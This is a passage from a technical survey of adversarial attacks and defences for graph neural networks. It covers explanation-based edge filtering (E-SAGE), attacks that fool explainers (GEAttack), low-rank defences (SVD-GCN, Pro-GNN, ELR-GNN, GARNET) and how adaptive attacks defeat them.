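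In their only evasion experiment, Yuan and colleagues tested E-SAGE on a GCN against the node-injection attack that *TDGIA* (2021) introduced. This attack doesn't need access to the model's parameters. It adds new nodes where the graph's structure makes the model vulnerable, and it did more damage than the best entry in a 2020 competition while injecting only 1 per cent as many nodes as it targeted. Yuan and colleagues report that E-SAGE maintained accuracy, but they show the result only in a chart. They did not test the defence against attacks that rewire existing nodes, such as Nettack or PR-BCD.

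The experiment did reveal a problem with deleting edges in a single pass. TDGIA can attach several groups of nodes to one target, and the most influential adversarial edges then make the others look unimportant. For example, suppose that three adversarial edges raise the probability of the wrong class through

$$F = \min(1,\ 3x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$$

Their scores are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. For a target with twelve edges, the threshold is 0.45, so a single pass deletes only the first edge, and the other two still keep F at 1. When E-SAGE recomputes the scores, the remaining two get 0.5 each. After it deletes one of them, the last gets a score of 1, and E-SAGE deletes that too. The cap for twelve edges is three, which is just enough here.

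Repetition doesn't help if no edge exceeds the threshold. With F = min(1, x₁ + x₂ + x₃), each edge has a score of ⅓ and E-SAGE stops immediately, although the three edges together have changed the prediction completely. The scores always add up to the total change in the output. This total can't exceed 1 if the output is a probability, as thresholds between 0.45 and 0.78 suggest, so an attacker can keep each score below the threshold by dividing the change among several edges. Genuine edges that oppose the wrong class have negative scores, which increases the total score shared by the adversarial edges, so real graphs would be less favourable to the attacker than this example.

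A single adversarial edge may also go undetected at a low-degree node. If an attacker adds a second edge to a node that had only one, the threshold becomes 0.75. An edge that raises the probability of the wrong class from 0.1 to 0.8 would score about 0.7, assuming the score matches its actual effect, so E-SAGE would leave it in place. An attacker could try to avoid detection by aiming for a barely wrong prediction instead of a confident one.

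No one appears to have published an attack designed to defeat E-SAGE. Yuan and colleagues propose future work on triggers that are less visible to explanation methods. They modified UGBA to attach two or three triggers to the same node, and E-SAGE still lowered its success rate, but that attack is not designed to keep the scores below the threshold.

E-SAGE is also slow. Simplifying the neighbourhood reduced its running time from 1.24 to 0.73 seconds on Flickr, and from 4.62 to 2.43 seconds on Ogbn-Arxiv. If these are times for one node, as the description of the method suggests, defending every node would take about 18 hours on Flickr and more than four days on Ogbn-Arxiv. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that filters based on cosine similarity are much faster. E-SAGE would be easier to justify for a few important decisions, such as whether to release a large payment, than for routine classification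 of a whole network.

### An earlier defence for whole graphs

Before E-SAGE, Jiang and Li (2022) used integrated gradients in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* to detect backdoors in graph classification, where the model assigns one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule. Their method deletes edges only from graphs it has already flagged as suspicious.

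The decision depends on two tests of the edges that integrated gradients mark as important. Fidelity is the drop in the predicted probability after deleting those edges, and infidelity is the drop after deleting all the others. The explainability score is fidelity minus infidelity. Suppose a model assigns a graph to a class with probability 0.95. If the probability falls to 0.15 without the important edges but only to 0.93 with those edges alone, the score is 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78. In a clean graph, the evidence is usually spread over more edges, so the two drops might be 0.20 and 0.15, for a score of 0.05.

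Jiang and Li compute this score for a small set of clean graphs and use the highest value as the threshold. The defender doesn't know the size of the trigger, so the method uses the spread of the edges' importance scores to estimate how many edges to delete. A small trigger concentrates importance in a few edges, while a large one divides it among many.

In one experiment on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, the defence reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack from 77 to 5 per cent. Most of the malicious graphs it missed were sparse. Jiang and Li explain that every edge in a sparse graph matters to the prediction, so a trigger is hard to tell from genuine structure. E-SAGE has the same difficulty with low-degree nodes in Cora, which are also the easiest nodes to attack.

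E-SAGE uses a fixed threshold formula, so it does not need clean graphs. However, the formula's constants may not suit a new graph or model, whereas Jiang and Li's threshold comes from the defender's own data.

Later backdoor defences have mostly taken other approaches. *DMGNN* (2024) uses counterfactual explanations, which identify changes to the graph that would alter the prediction. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drops edges and measures how much the predictions vary. No later defence against adversarial edges seems to rely on integrated gradients, and E-SAGE has received little independent testing. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025), for instance, tests its attack against similarity pruning and the edge-dropping defence, but not against E-SAGE.

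### Using an explainer to inspect a suspicious prediction

An explanation can also help a human inspector who suspects that a prediction is wrong. In *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021) tested whether such an inspector could use GNNExplainer, a different method from integrated gradients, to find the adversarial edges. GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights by gradient descent to make the weighted graph support the model's prediction as strongly as possible, and returns the edges with the largest weights.

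Fan and colleagues used Nettack to add edges around target nodes in Cora and Citeseer, then checked how high GNNExplainer ranked these edges. They measured this with NDCG, which is 1 if all the adversarial edges are at the top of the ranking and falls as they move down. For low-degree nodes, NDCG was around 0.4, which they consider quite high.

Other figures from the same paper make this less impressive. In the main experiment, a white-box evasion test, the top 15 edges on Cora included 64 per cent of the edges that Nettack had added, but only 13 per cent of the edges on those lists were adversarial. When an attacker instead connected the targets to random nodes of the desired class, the lists included 55 per cent of the added edges. On Citeseer, they included 66 per cent of the edges added by Nettack and 64 per cent of those added at random. A low-degree node may have only a few dozen edges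 within two steps, so a list of 15 will include many added edges by chance. GNNExplainer can narrow the search for a human inspector, but deleting every edge on its list would remove mostly genuine ones.

### Attacks that fool the model and its explanation

Fan and colleagues then designed GEAttack, which changes the prediction while keeping the added edges out of the explanation. These goals conflict, because an edge that matters to the prediction should also matter to its explanation. For a target node i, GEAttack minimises

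$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GNN}}(\tilde{A}) + \lambda \sum_{j} M^{(T)}_{ij} B_{ij}$$

The first term is small when the model assigns the target to the attacker's chosen class. M⁽ᵀ⁾ contains the edge weights that GNNExplainer would have after T steps of gradient descent on the edited graph. B is 0 for edges in the clean graph and initially 1 for all other pairs, so the second term penalises importance only for new edges. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

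To add an edge, the attacker simulates T steps of the explainer, computes how each possible edge would affect both terms, and chooses the best one. The gradient has to pass back through all T steps, but fewer than three steps were enough for good results. On Cora, the attack succeeded on every target with λ = 20 and on 95 per cent with λ = 50.

With its chosen settings, GEAttack had a 100 per cent success rate on all three networks in the main experiment. The table shows how visible the added edges were to GNNExplainer, measured by NDCG in per cent. Lower values are better for the attacker. ACM is a network of papers, with edges between those that share an author.

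| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random additions | 34.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 |
| Single-step gradient, chosen class | 43.4 | 46.6 | 38.2 |
| Nettack | 36.5 | 38.5 | 46.9 |
| Wu and colleagues' integrated-gradients attack | 38.1 | 40.3 | 41.2 |
| GEAttack | 35.6 | 36.1 | 24.4 |

On ACM, the edges GEAttack added were roughly half as visible as Nettack's. On Cora, GEAttack lowered visibility by less than one point, which is within the variation between runs, and the top 15 edges included slightly more of GEAttack's edges than of Nettack's. The claim that GEAttack is much harder to detect therefore holds for ACM, but hardly for Cora.

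Fan and colleagues also tested a cruder way to hide the edges. They ran GNNExplainer first and then prevented the gradient attack from using any node in the explanation. On Cora, the added edges remained as visible as before, because the explainer produces a new explanation for the edited graph. GEAttack works better because it predicts this new explanation.

GEAttack also worked against PGExplainer, which trains a separate network to produce explanations. On Citeseer, NDCG was 23.1 per cent under Nettack and 16.5 per cent under GEAttack.

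Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, study an attacker who wants to change the explanation but leave the prediction correct. In their example, a malicious user on a social network gains links to normal users. The model still detects the malicious user, but the explanation now implicates the normal ones.

Their attacker knows the explainer's loss function and which edges it originally returned, but not its parameters. The attacker must not delete those edges, can make only a small number of edits, and must keep the degree distribution almost unchanged. On MUTAG, two edits replaced 70 per cent of the edges in one explainer's explanations, compared with 26 per cent for random edits. On Ogbn-products, ten edits replaced 42 per cent of GNNExplainer's edges, compared with 21 per cent for random ones.

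These results are a reason not to treat the edges in an explanation as evidence of who attacked the graph. They are weaker evidence about whether an attacker can hide edges that cause an error, because Li and colleagues' attack has to keep the prediction correct.

Neither study tests integrated gradients as an explainer, and Fan and colleagues include them only as a rival attack. In the closest test, Li and colleagues applied their edited graphs to an explainer that ranks edges by the ordinary gradient of the prediction. Although the attacker had designed the edits for a different explainer, they replaced 42 per cent of the edges in its explanations on Ogbn-products and 54 per cent on MUTAG, compared with 19 and 18 per cent for random edits. Averaging the gradient along a path, as integrated gradients do, might make explanations more stable, but no one seems to have tested this under attack.

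GEAttack could probably be adapted to E-SAGE. Integrated gradients have no training loop that the attacker would need to simulate, so the second term in GEAttack's objective could penalise the scores directly. The attacker would also have an easier goal than in Fan and colleagues' experiments, because the added edges would only have to stay below E-SAGE's threshold, rather than rank below genuine edges to hide from an inspector.

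## Does a low-rank approximation of the graph remove adversarial edits?

Similarity filters and E-SAGE evaluate edges one at a time, whereas a low-rank defence replaces the whole adjacency matrix with an approximation built from its largest singular values. This is meant to preserve the broad pattern of connections while losing a few odd edges. It worked well against attackers who didn't know about the defence, but the best-known version was less robust than an undefended GCN against an attacker who did.

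### Nettack's trace in the singular values

Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, compared the singular values of a graph before and after Nettack attacked one node. The large singular values barely changed, and the differences appeared mainly among the small ones. They attribute this to a few edits at one node having a much weaker effect on the singular values than the graph's regular structure does. They call Nettack a "high-rank" attack, meaning that it disturbs components far down the ranking, where the singular values are small.

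Their defence, now usually called SVD-GCN, truncates the matrix's singular value decomposition, keeping only the r largest singular values and their vectors:

$$A_r = \sum_{i \le r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Truncating a matrix A to rank r keeps only its r largest singular values σ. No other matrix of rank r is closer to A, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Entezari and colleagues truncate the attacked adjacency matrix and the feature matrix in this way, then train a GCN on the results.

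### The eight-node graph after truncation

In the eight-node graph from the first section, the attacker added an edge between nodes 4 and 5, which belong to different groups. Truncating the attacked matrix gives the following entries:

| Pair of nodes | Attacked graph | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 (adversarial edge) | 1 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| 1 and 2 (genuine edge) | 1 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
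| 1 and 4 (genuine edge) | 1 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 4 and 6 (no edge) | 0 | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| 1 and 6 (no edge) | 0 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

At rank 2, the adversarial edge between nodes 4 and 5 keeps about a third of its weight, while genuine edges keep about three quarters. But a genuine edge between nodes 4 and 5 would shrink just as much, because the calculation doesn't depend on who added the edge. In a citation network, truncation therefore also weakens genuine citations between fields.

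The truncated matrix is also dense. The attacked graph's adjacency matrix has 26 non-zero entries out of 64, while the rank-2 version has 64, some of them negative. For Pubmed, a dense matrix has 389 million entries, compared with about 89,000 non-zero entries in the sparse one.

Truncation moves some of the adversarial edge's weight to new, weak links between node 4 and nodes 6, 7 and 8. Node 4's total weight to the other group is now 0.82, not much below the original 1. With features of +1 and −1, multiplying twice by the normalised matrix (leaving out the learned parameters) gives node 4 a value of 0.61, compared with 0.65 without truncation, so the defence makes things slightly worse here.

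A low-rank approximation does help against a neighbour with an extreme feature. If node 5 has the feature −5, node 4's plain average on the attacked graph is −0.20, which gives the wrong class. At rank 2, the weighted average is +0.38, because the approximation shifts much of node 4's link weight to the other group onto nodes with the ordinary feature −1.

### Choosing the rank

A small r discards more of the attack, but also more of the graph. To choose it, Entezari and colleagues consider the difference between the attacked and clean matrices. If an attacker makes n edits at one node, the edited pairs form a star around that node, and the largest singular value of the difference is √n. Nettack makes d + 2 edits against a target with d neighbours. They argue that truncation eliminates the edits if

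$$\sqrt{d+2} < \sigma_r, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad d < \sigma_r^2 - 2$$

For example, σ_r = 5 would cover targets with fewer than 23 neighbours. The defender fits a power law to the graph's degrees and picks r so that few nodes exceed the degree limit. At rank 10, the estimated share of nodes with a degree of at least σ_r² was 0.13 per cent on Citeseer, 0.19 per cent on Cora ML and 0.37 per cent on Polblogs.

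The argument treats the graph and the edits as if they were decomposed separately, but truncation applies to their sum. In the eight-node graph, the single added edge has a singular value of 1, well below the second singular value of 2.79, so the argument implies that a rank-2 approximation should remove it. The approximation instead leaves the edge with a weight of 0.36, and a rank-3 approximation raises that weight above its original value of 1. The rule is best treated as a rough guide to how conspicuous an attack is.

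### Results against Nettack, and an attack on the defence

Entezari and colleagues tried ranks of 5, 10, 15 and 50, and rank 10 gave the best results. In these poisoning experiments, Nettack changed edges and features around 40 target nodes in each of five random splits of the data, and the GCN was then trained on the attacked graph. The table shows the share of targets classified correctly.

| | Citeseer | Cora ML | Polblogs |
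|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, clean graph | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| GCN, Nettack | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06–0.09 |
| SVD-GCN, clean graph | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| SVD-GCN, Nettack | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| SVD-GCN, LowBlow | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

Truncation undid most of the damage from Nettack but lowered accuracy on the clean graph by three to six percentage points. The Nettack edits were not adapted to the defence.

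The paper also tests t-PINE, an older method that computes low-dimensional node vectors from a low-rank decomposition of the edges and features together. Nettack lowered its score only from 0.74 to 0.72 on Citeseer, but from 0.87 to 0.30 on Polblogs. Targets in Polblogs have more neighbours, so Nettack could make more edits there. This fits the idea behind the rule for choosing r, that larger attacks are more likely to affect the components that the approximation keeps.

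A defender may be able to get similar protection without altering the graph. In *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification*, Miller, Çamurcu and colleagues (2020) trained on labels for either high-degree nodes or nodes chosen so that as many unlabelled nodes as possible had a labelled neighbour. When Nettack poisoned the graph, the attacker often needed at least twice as many edits. Depending on the case, this way of choosing labels was competitive with a rank-10 approximation and with deleting edges between nodes that share no features, or still helped when combined with them.

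LowBlow, in the last row of the table, is Entezari and colleagues' own attack on SVD-GCN. It starts from the matrix of changes that Nettack made, replaces some of that matrix's largest singular values and vectors with those of the clean graph, and adds the result to the clean graph. The changes then lie in the components that truncation keeps. LowBlow roughly halved SVD-GCN's accuracy on the targets.

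Entezari and colleagues do not consider LowBlow a serious threat, because it visibly alters the degrees of the best-connected nodes. When they allowed only changes that preserved the degree distribution, the attack again affected mainly the small singular values. They conclude that unnoticeable attacks are high-rank and that truncation stops them. But LowBlow is an odd test of that claim, because it produces a dense matrix of fractional weights instead of adding and deleting a limited number of edges. Although LowBlow is noticeable, a better-designed attack might not be.

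### An attack designed for truncation

Mujkanovic and colleagues built an attack on SVD-GCN that changes only whole edges, within a budget. Nettack had failed because it used up its budget on edges that the truncation then removed. Gradient attacks had failed because they must differentiate through the decomposition, whose singular vectors can change drastically after a tiny edit when two singular values are close together.

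Their solution was to stop differentiating the decomposition and estimate how much of each edit would survive it. With v₁ to v_r as the main eigenvectors of the clean graph, they compute

$$P = \sum_{k \le r} v_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}$$

P projects any vector onto the space that the main eigenvectors span. Its diagonal entry P_jj is close to 1 if that space contains nearly the whole direction belonging to node j, and close to 0 if it contains almost none of it. The attack then replaces the truncated matrix with an approximation that has stable gradients:

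$$(A + \delta A)_r \approx A_r + \delta A \circ W$$

Here δA contains the attacker's edits, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. An edit with W = 0.02 has almost no effect on the attack's loss, so the attacker chooses other edits. The weights are only estimates, because they assume that the edits leave the eigenvectors roughly unchanged. In the eight-node graph, every pair of nodes has a weight of 0.25 at rank 2, but the adversarial edge actually keeps a value of 0.36.

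Mujkanovic and colleagues used the same weights to adapt other attacks. They added log W to Nettack's score for each edge. For the brute-force search, they dropped pairs with weights below 0.2 and tried the rest in descending order of weight.

Most edges are poor choices for an attacker. The diagonal of P always adds up to r, so at rank 50 on a graph of 2,485 nodes the average weight is only 0.02. Edges to a hub can be exceptions. Suppose a node has 50 neighbours that have no other edges, and the approximation keeps the two components that describe this star. The hub then has P_jj = 1, and each neighbour has P_ii = 0.02. A new edge between two of the neighbours has a weight of 0.02, but one between the hub and a node elsewhere in the graph has a weight of at least 0.5. The successful attacks on SVD-GCN did connect nodes of very high degree.

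On Cora ML, a global budget of 2 per cent of edges, or about 100, reduced test accuracy to below 24 per cent. With budgets of 5 per cent for evasion and 2.5 per cent for poisoning, accuracy was 9 per cent in one setting and 24 per cent in the other. Random guessing among the seven classes would give about 14 per cent. Even the single-step gradient attack, which did poorly against the study's other defences, was strong against this one once it used the weights.

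The first working version of the attack on SVD-GCN took about three days to develop, compared with half an hour for the Jaccard filter, so an evaluator could easily have missed the weakness. Edits that Mujkanovic and colleagues had designed against other defences had comparatively little effect on SVD-GCN, so testing it on a ready-made collection of attacked graphs would have made it look partly robust.

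These attacks also undermine the observation behind the defence, that adversarial edits mainly change the small singular values. They changed the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than attacks on an ordinary GCN did. Some effective attacks on an ordinary GCN also changed the large singular values, so the pattern seen with Nettack is not a general property of adversarial edits. Entezari and colleagues would call such changes noticeable, but Mujkanovic and colleagues reply that it is unclear how a defender would notice them without the clean graph for comparison.

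Truncating the features seems to add little robustness. In preliminary tests with attacks that changed only features, SVD-GCN was not considerably more robust than a GCN, even though the attacker did not take the defence into account.

### Rank is not frequency, and what this means for GF-Attack

Low-rank truncation of the adjacency matrix can keep high frequencies, meaning patterns that change sharply from one node to its neighbours. The matrix's eigenvalues add up to zero, so some must be negative. A large negative eigenvalue belongs to a pattern that changes sign across most edges. Singular values ignore the sign of the eigenvalue, so this pattern has a large singular value and truncation tends to keep it. Papers on low-rank defences often describe truncation as removing high frequencies, which would be correct if all the eigenvalues were positive, as Mujkanovic and colleagues assume.

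The star with 50 neighbours has two non-zero eigenvalues, +√50 and −√50. In the first eigenvector, the hub and its neighbours have the same sign. In the second, the hub has the opposite sign from all its neighbours, which is the least smooth pattern possible. Both have the same singular value, so truncation does not favour the smooth one. Truncation discards the components with eigenvalues near zero, which are in the middle of the frequency range.

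This explains the jump at rank 3 in the eight-node graph. The third-largest singular value, 1.79, comes from the eigenvalue −1.79. Its eigenvector changes sign across the adversarial edge and across every other edge at nodes 4 and 5. That component contributes 0.74 to the adversarial entry.

GF-Attack, the black-box attack whose objective also contains a low-rank approximation, orders eigenvalues by signed value and is designed to strengthen the lowest ones, including large negative eigenvalues that SVD-GCN may keep. The two methods also decompose different matrices, because GF-Attack normalises by node degree first and SVD-GCN only after truncation. The components that GF-Attack strengthens are therefore not simply those that SVD-GCN removes.

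No published experiment seems to have tested SVD-GCN against GF-Attack, and theory gives only hints about the result. GF-Attack doesn't look for edges that survive truncation, so it might waste much of its budget, as Nettack does. But its estimate for a negative eigenvalue favours edges between nodes with large entries in the corresponding eigenvector, and truncation may preserve some of these. A restricted black-box attacker could also compute the weights W without knowing the model's parameters, because W depends only on the graph and the rank.

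### Learning the low-rank graph during training

SVD-GCN cleans the graph once and then trains on whatever is left. Pro-GNN, introduced in *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020), adjusts the graph while it trains the model. It starts from the attacked matrix A and learns a new matrix S together with the GCN's parameters. In essence it minimises

$$\ell_{\text{train}} + \beta_1\|S - A\|_F^2 + \beta_2\, F(S, X) + \beta_3\|S\|_* + \beta_4\|S\|_1$$

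The first term is the usual training loss, and the second keeps S close to the graph the defender received. F grows when S gives a large weight to an edge between nodes with different features. The last two terms are the sum of the singular values of S, which favours low rank, and the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which favours few edges.

To update S, Pro-GNN first takes a gradient step on the first three terms. It then decomposes S, subtracts a small constant from every singular value and sets any negative results to zero. Finally, it shrinks every entry towards zero in the same way and clips the entries to between 0 and 1. The repeated decompositions take a great deal of computation.

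Alchihabi, En and Guo (2023), in *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks*, proposed a faster method, ELR-GNN. It computes the d largest singular values once and then leaves them fixed, since attacks supposedly do not change them. During training it learns only the singular vectors:

$$A_d = \Lambda\Lambda^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = U_d S_d^{1/2}$$

S_d contains the singular values, and U_d contains the singular vectors. ELR-GNN sets every entry of A_d below a threshold to zero, which makes the matrix sparse again. Its loss penalises the distance to the attacked graph and the sum of squared entries in Λ. That sum equals the sum of the singular values of ΛΛᵀ before the threshold, so ELR-GNN applies the same kind of low-rank penalty as Pro-GNN but does not repeat the decomposition.

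As written, the formula also reverses the sign of components with negative eigenvalues, because ΛΛᵀ can't have negative eigenvalues. In the eight-node graph at rank 3, before any training, this changes the adversarial entry from 1.10 to −0.39, and the threshold then removes it. Genuine edges keep values between 0.57 and 0.79. This effect may be one reason ELR-GNN does so much better than plain truncation, although Alchihabi and colleagues don't discuss it.

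The table shows accuracy on Cora after poisoning by Mettack. Alchihabi and colleagues ran ELR-GNN themselves and took the other figures from the Pro-GNN paper.

| Edges changed | GCN | SVD-GCN | Pro-GNN | ELR-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.5% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 80.7% |
| 5% | 76.5% | 78.3% | 82.2% | 80.5% |
| 15% | 65.1% | 66.6% | 76.4% | 77.6% |
| 25% | 47.5% | 52.0% | 69.7% | 76.7% |

SVD-GCN works against Nettack but barely improves on the undefended GCN against Mettack, which spreads its edits over the whole graph. This happens even though Mettack isn't tailored to the defence.

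Pro-GNN is much more accurate than SVD-GCN, but on Cora most of the gain comes from comparing features, as a similarity filter does, rather than from low rank. When Mettack changed 25 per cent of the edges, Pro-GNN led SVD-GCN by 17.7 points. Without the feature term, its accuracy was about 13 points lower, at 56.5 per cent. On Citeseer, the feature term added less than three points.

ELR-GNN is the most accurate of the four when Mettack changes many edges, and it took about two minutes on Cora, while Pro-GNN took nearly 19 hours. Its advantage is less consistent on Polblogs, where Pro-GNN without the feature term did better at budgets between 10 and 20 per cent. ELR-GNN also needs a good starting decomposition on Polblogs. When Alchihabi and colleagues started with random vectors, accuracy was close to 50 per cent at nearly every budget, including on the clean graph.

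Pro-GNN has been tested against adaptive attacks, but the ELR-GNN paper reports no such tests. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed a combination of techniques to attack Pro-GNN successfully. Edits computed against one trained copy often failed when training started from a different random seed, so they used several copies and picked one at random for each gradient step. They left out the low-rank penalty when training these copies, which saved time without weakening the attack. For poisoning, they also started the search from edits that already worked against an ordinary GCN.

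Their experience suggests that Pro-GNN's low-rank penalty does little to stop an informed attacker. ELR-GNN looks easier to attack in one respect, because its matrix is an explicit product with simple gradients after the initial decomposition. It also assumes that attacks don't change the largest singular values, an assumption that the tailored attack on SVD-GCN violates.

Both methods are better suited to defending against poisoning than evasion. They learn the cleaned graph during training, so if the graph is edited afterwards, the defender would have to learn a new one, which takes hours with Pro-GNN. SVD-GCN only has to compute a new truncated SVD.

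### Rebuilding the graph from its main eigenvectors

Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GARNET*, argue that truncation throws away too much. A rank-50 approximation has a far lower rank than the clean Cora graph, and in their tests it cost a GCN between seven and eight points of accuracy on clean data. Keeping thousands of components would fix this but takes too much computation. GARNET instead uses a few components to build a new sparse graph of much higher rank:

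1. Compute the r smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian and their eigenvectors. Deng and colleagues set r to about ten times the number of classes, which gave 50 on the small networks.
2. Give each node a vector of its entries in these eigenvectors, with the k-th entry multiplied by √|1 − λ_k|.
3. Connect each node to the 30 or 50 nodes with the closest vectors.
4. Compute a similar set of vectors for the new graph, and delete edges between nodes that are close together there relative to their distance in the original vectors.
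5. Train an ordinary GNN on the result.

An adversarial edge affects the new graph only if it moves the nodes' vectors enough to change which nodes are close to each other. GARNET uses the small Laplacian eigenvalues, which correspond to smooth patterns, so unlike SVD-GCN it selects by frequency.

Deng and colleagues support the third step with a theorem that nodes joined by a genuine edge have close vectors. They claim that the squared distances, summed over all edges, are at most 0.25r. The proof omits a factor that depends on node degree, and the bound fails for hubs. For the star with 50 neighbours and r = 1, the sum is 18.4, while the bound is 0.25. The hub's vector is far from those of all its neighbours, so the new graph may not preserve the hub's genuine edges. The evidence for GARNET therefore comes from its experiments.

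The following table gives a GCN's accuracy after poisoning, with five edits per target for Nettack and 20 per cent of the edges for Mettack:

| Network and attack | No defence | SVD-GCN | Pro-GNN | GARNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, Nettack | 55.7% | 60.3% | 65.4% | 67.0% |
| Cora, Mettack | 56.3% | 62.4% | 72.3% | 73.9% |
| Pubmed, Nettack | 66.7% | 79.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |
| Pubmed, Mettack | 77.2% | 84.3% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

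GARNET leads Pro-GNN by under two points on Cora, about the size of the variation between runs, but is clearly ahead on Pubmed under Nettack. It also works on heterophilous graphs, where the other low-rank defences reduce accuracy. One test used GPRGNN, a GNN with a learned graph filter that can adapt to heterophily, on Squirrel, a network of web pages. Under Mettack, its accuracy was 35.2 per cent with no defence. SVD truncation lowered this to 23.9 per cent and Pro-GNN to 29.4, while GARNET raised it to 42.0.

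GARNET's new graph is sparse, so the method can handle networks for which the dense methods run out of memory. On Ogbn-Arxiv, a greedy relative of PR-BCD with a budget of 50 per cent reduced a GCN's accuracy from 70.7 to 39.1 per cent, while GARNET reached 60.9 per cent. Deng and colleagues don't describe adapting this attack to the defence.

Their section on adaptive attacks uses a Mettack-based version of LowBlow. On Cora with a 20 per cent budget, GPRGNN's accuracy was 74.8 per cent without a defence, 26.0 with SVD truncation, 69.9 with Pro-GNN and 77.7 with GARNET. This is independent evidence that truncation can make a model much more fragile. It is weak evidence about GARNET, because LowBlow targets truncation and not the construction of a new graph.

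Deng and colleagues chose LowBlow because GARNET's nearest-neighbour search has no useful gradient, which makes it hard to optimise an attack on GARNET directly. Mujkanovic and colleagues got around a similar obstacle in SVD-GCN by using an approximation. An attacker could look for edits that move a target's vector towards nodes of another class, or use an evolutionary search such as EvA, which needs no gradients. Until someone tries such an attack, GARNET's results show only that it resists edits designed for other models.

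## Do these defences hold against an attacker who knows about them?

Most of the defences described so far did well against attacks designed without them in mind, but several lost much of their protection against attacks designed to defeat them. Such adaptive attacks are the usual test of a defence in research on image classifiers, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*. Graph researchers were slower to adopt them. In 2021, *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* tested its own defence with adaptive attacks and remarked that most defences for GNNs had never been tested this way.

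In a later, more systematic test, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by how they work, chose seven well-known ones and wrote adaptive attacks for each. On average, these attacks reduced measured robustness by about 40 per cent, and almost half the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. Two of the seven, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, kept some of their advantage in some settings.

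### The seven defences and the baseline

Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and Pro-GNN change the graph. GNNGuard, RGCN and Soft-Median-GDC change how the model combines information from a node's neighbours. Soft-Median-GDC, for example, gives less weight to neighbours far from the median. GRAND mainly changes the training.

Feng and colleagues proposed GRAND in 2020 for learning from few labels. During training, it repeatedly sets the features of randomly chosen nodes to zero and penalises the model if its predictions differ between the resulting copies, so the model learns not to rely on any single neighbour. GRAND also replaces the repeated mixing of a GCN with an average over different numbers of rounds:

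$$\bar{X} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} \hat{A}^k X$$

The k = 0 term contains each node's own features, which changes to the edges cannot affect. In the eight-node graph with the adversarial edge between nodes 4 and 5, two rounds of mixing reduce node 4's value from 1 to 0.65. With K = 2, GRAND averages the values after zero, one and two rounds, which gives (1 + 0.67 + 0.65)/3 = 0.77.

RGCN, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2019, represents each node by a normal distribution instead of a single vector. Each hidden feature of node j has a mean μ and a variance s, and neighbours with a large variance count for less. For one layer and one feature, leaving out the learned matrix and the activation function, the new mean is

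$$\mu'_i = \sum_{j} \frac{e^{-\gamma s_j}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}}\;\mu_j$$

where the sum includes node i itself. With γ = 1, a neighbour with a variance of 0.1 keeps 90 per cent of its weight, and one with a variance of 2 keeps 14 per cent. This helps only if adversarial neighbours have large variances, and nothing guarantees that. An ordinary paper on another topic, with neighbours on that same topic, may well have a small variance and still be a harmful neighbour.

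Mujkanovic and colleagues tested global and local attacks, under both evasion and poisoning, on Cora ML and Citeseer. They also tuned the defences carefully. Li and colleagues, who reused the settings, report that the tuned defences were more accurate than in their original papers. Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the undefended GCN just as carefully. It has 64 hidden features and an unusually high dropout rate, with a random 90 per cent of those features set to zero at each training step. Tuning the baseline matters because a defence can look good only because its inventors compared it with a GCN at default settings.

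### Building an attack for a particular defence

Mujkanovic and colleagues describe six steps for building an adaptive attack:

1. Work out how the defence is meant to stop an attack, and which edits it would let through.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses. The evaluator can reuse edits that worked against a similar model, or run the greedy brute-force search on single nodes, which needs no gradients.
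3. Attack the defended model with its own gradients, first with the cheap single-step attack and then with a stronger one such as PGD. For poisoning, the gradient should pass back through the training procedure. Their Meta-PGD attack does this.
4. Find out whether any part of the defence makes the gradients useless, and replace or leave out that part during the search.
5. Choose a loss that rises when accuracy falls.
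6. Tune the attack's own settings, such as the number of steps and the step size.

The evaluator then tests the edits on the complete defence. Leaving out a component in the fourth step affects only the search, so it can't make the defence look weaker than it is.

A defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients and still be vulnerable. GNNGuard, for example, drops edges between nodes whose cosine similarity is below 0.1. In the second layer, this similarity depends on hidden features, which an attacker can influence by adding edges elsewhere. But raising the similarity from 0.05 to 0.06 still leaves the edge out, so the model's output does not change and the gradient is zero. An attacker following the gradient cannot tell that raising the similarity to 0.11 would restore the edge. The attacker can solve this by replacing the sudden cut-off with a smooth curve while searching for edits.

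SVD-GCN has the opposite problem, gradients that are far too large. When a matrix A changes slightly by dA, its eigenvector $u_i$ changes by

$$du_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{u_j^{\top}\, dA\, u_i}{\lambda_i - \lambda_j}\; u_j$$

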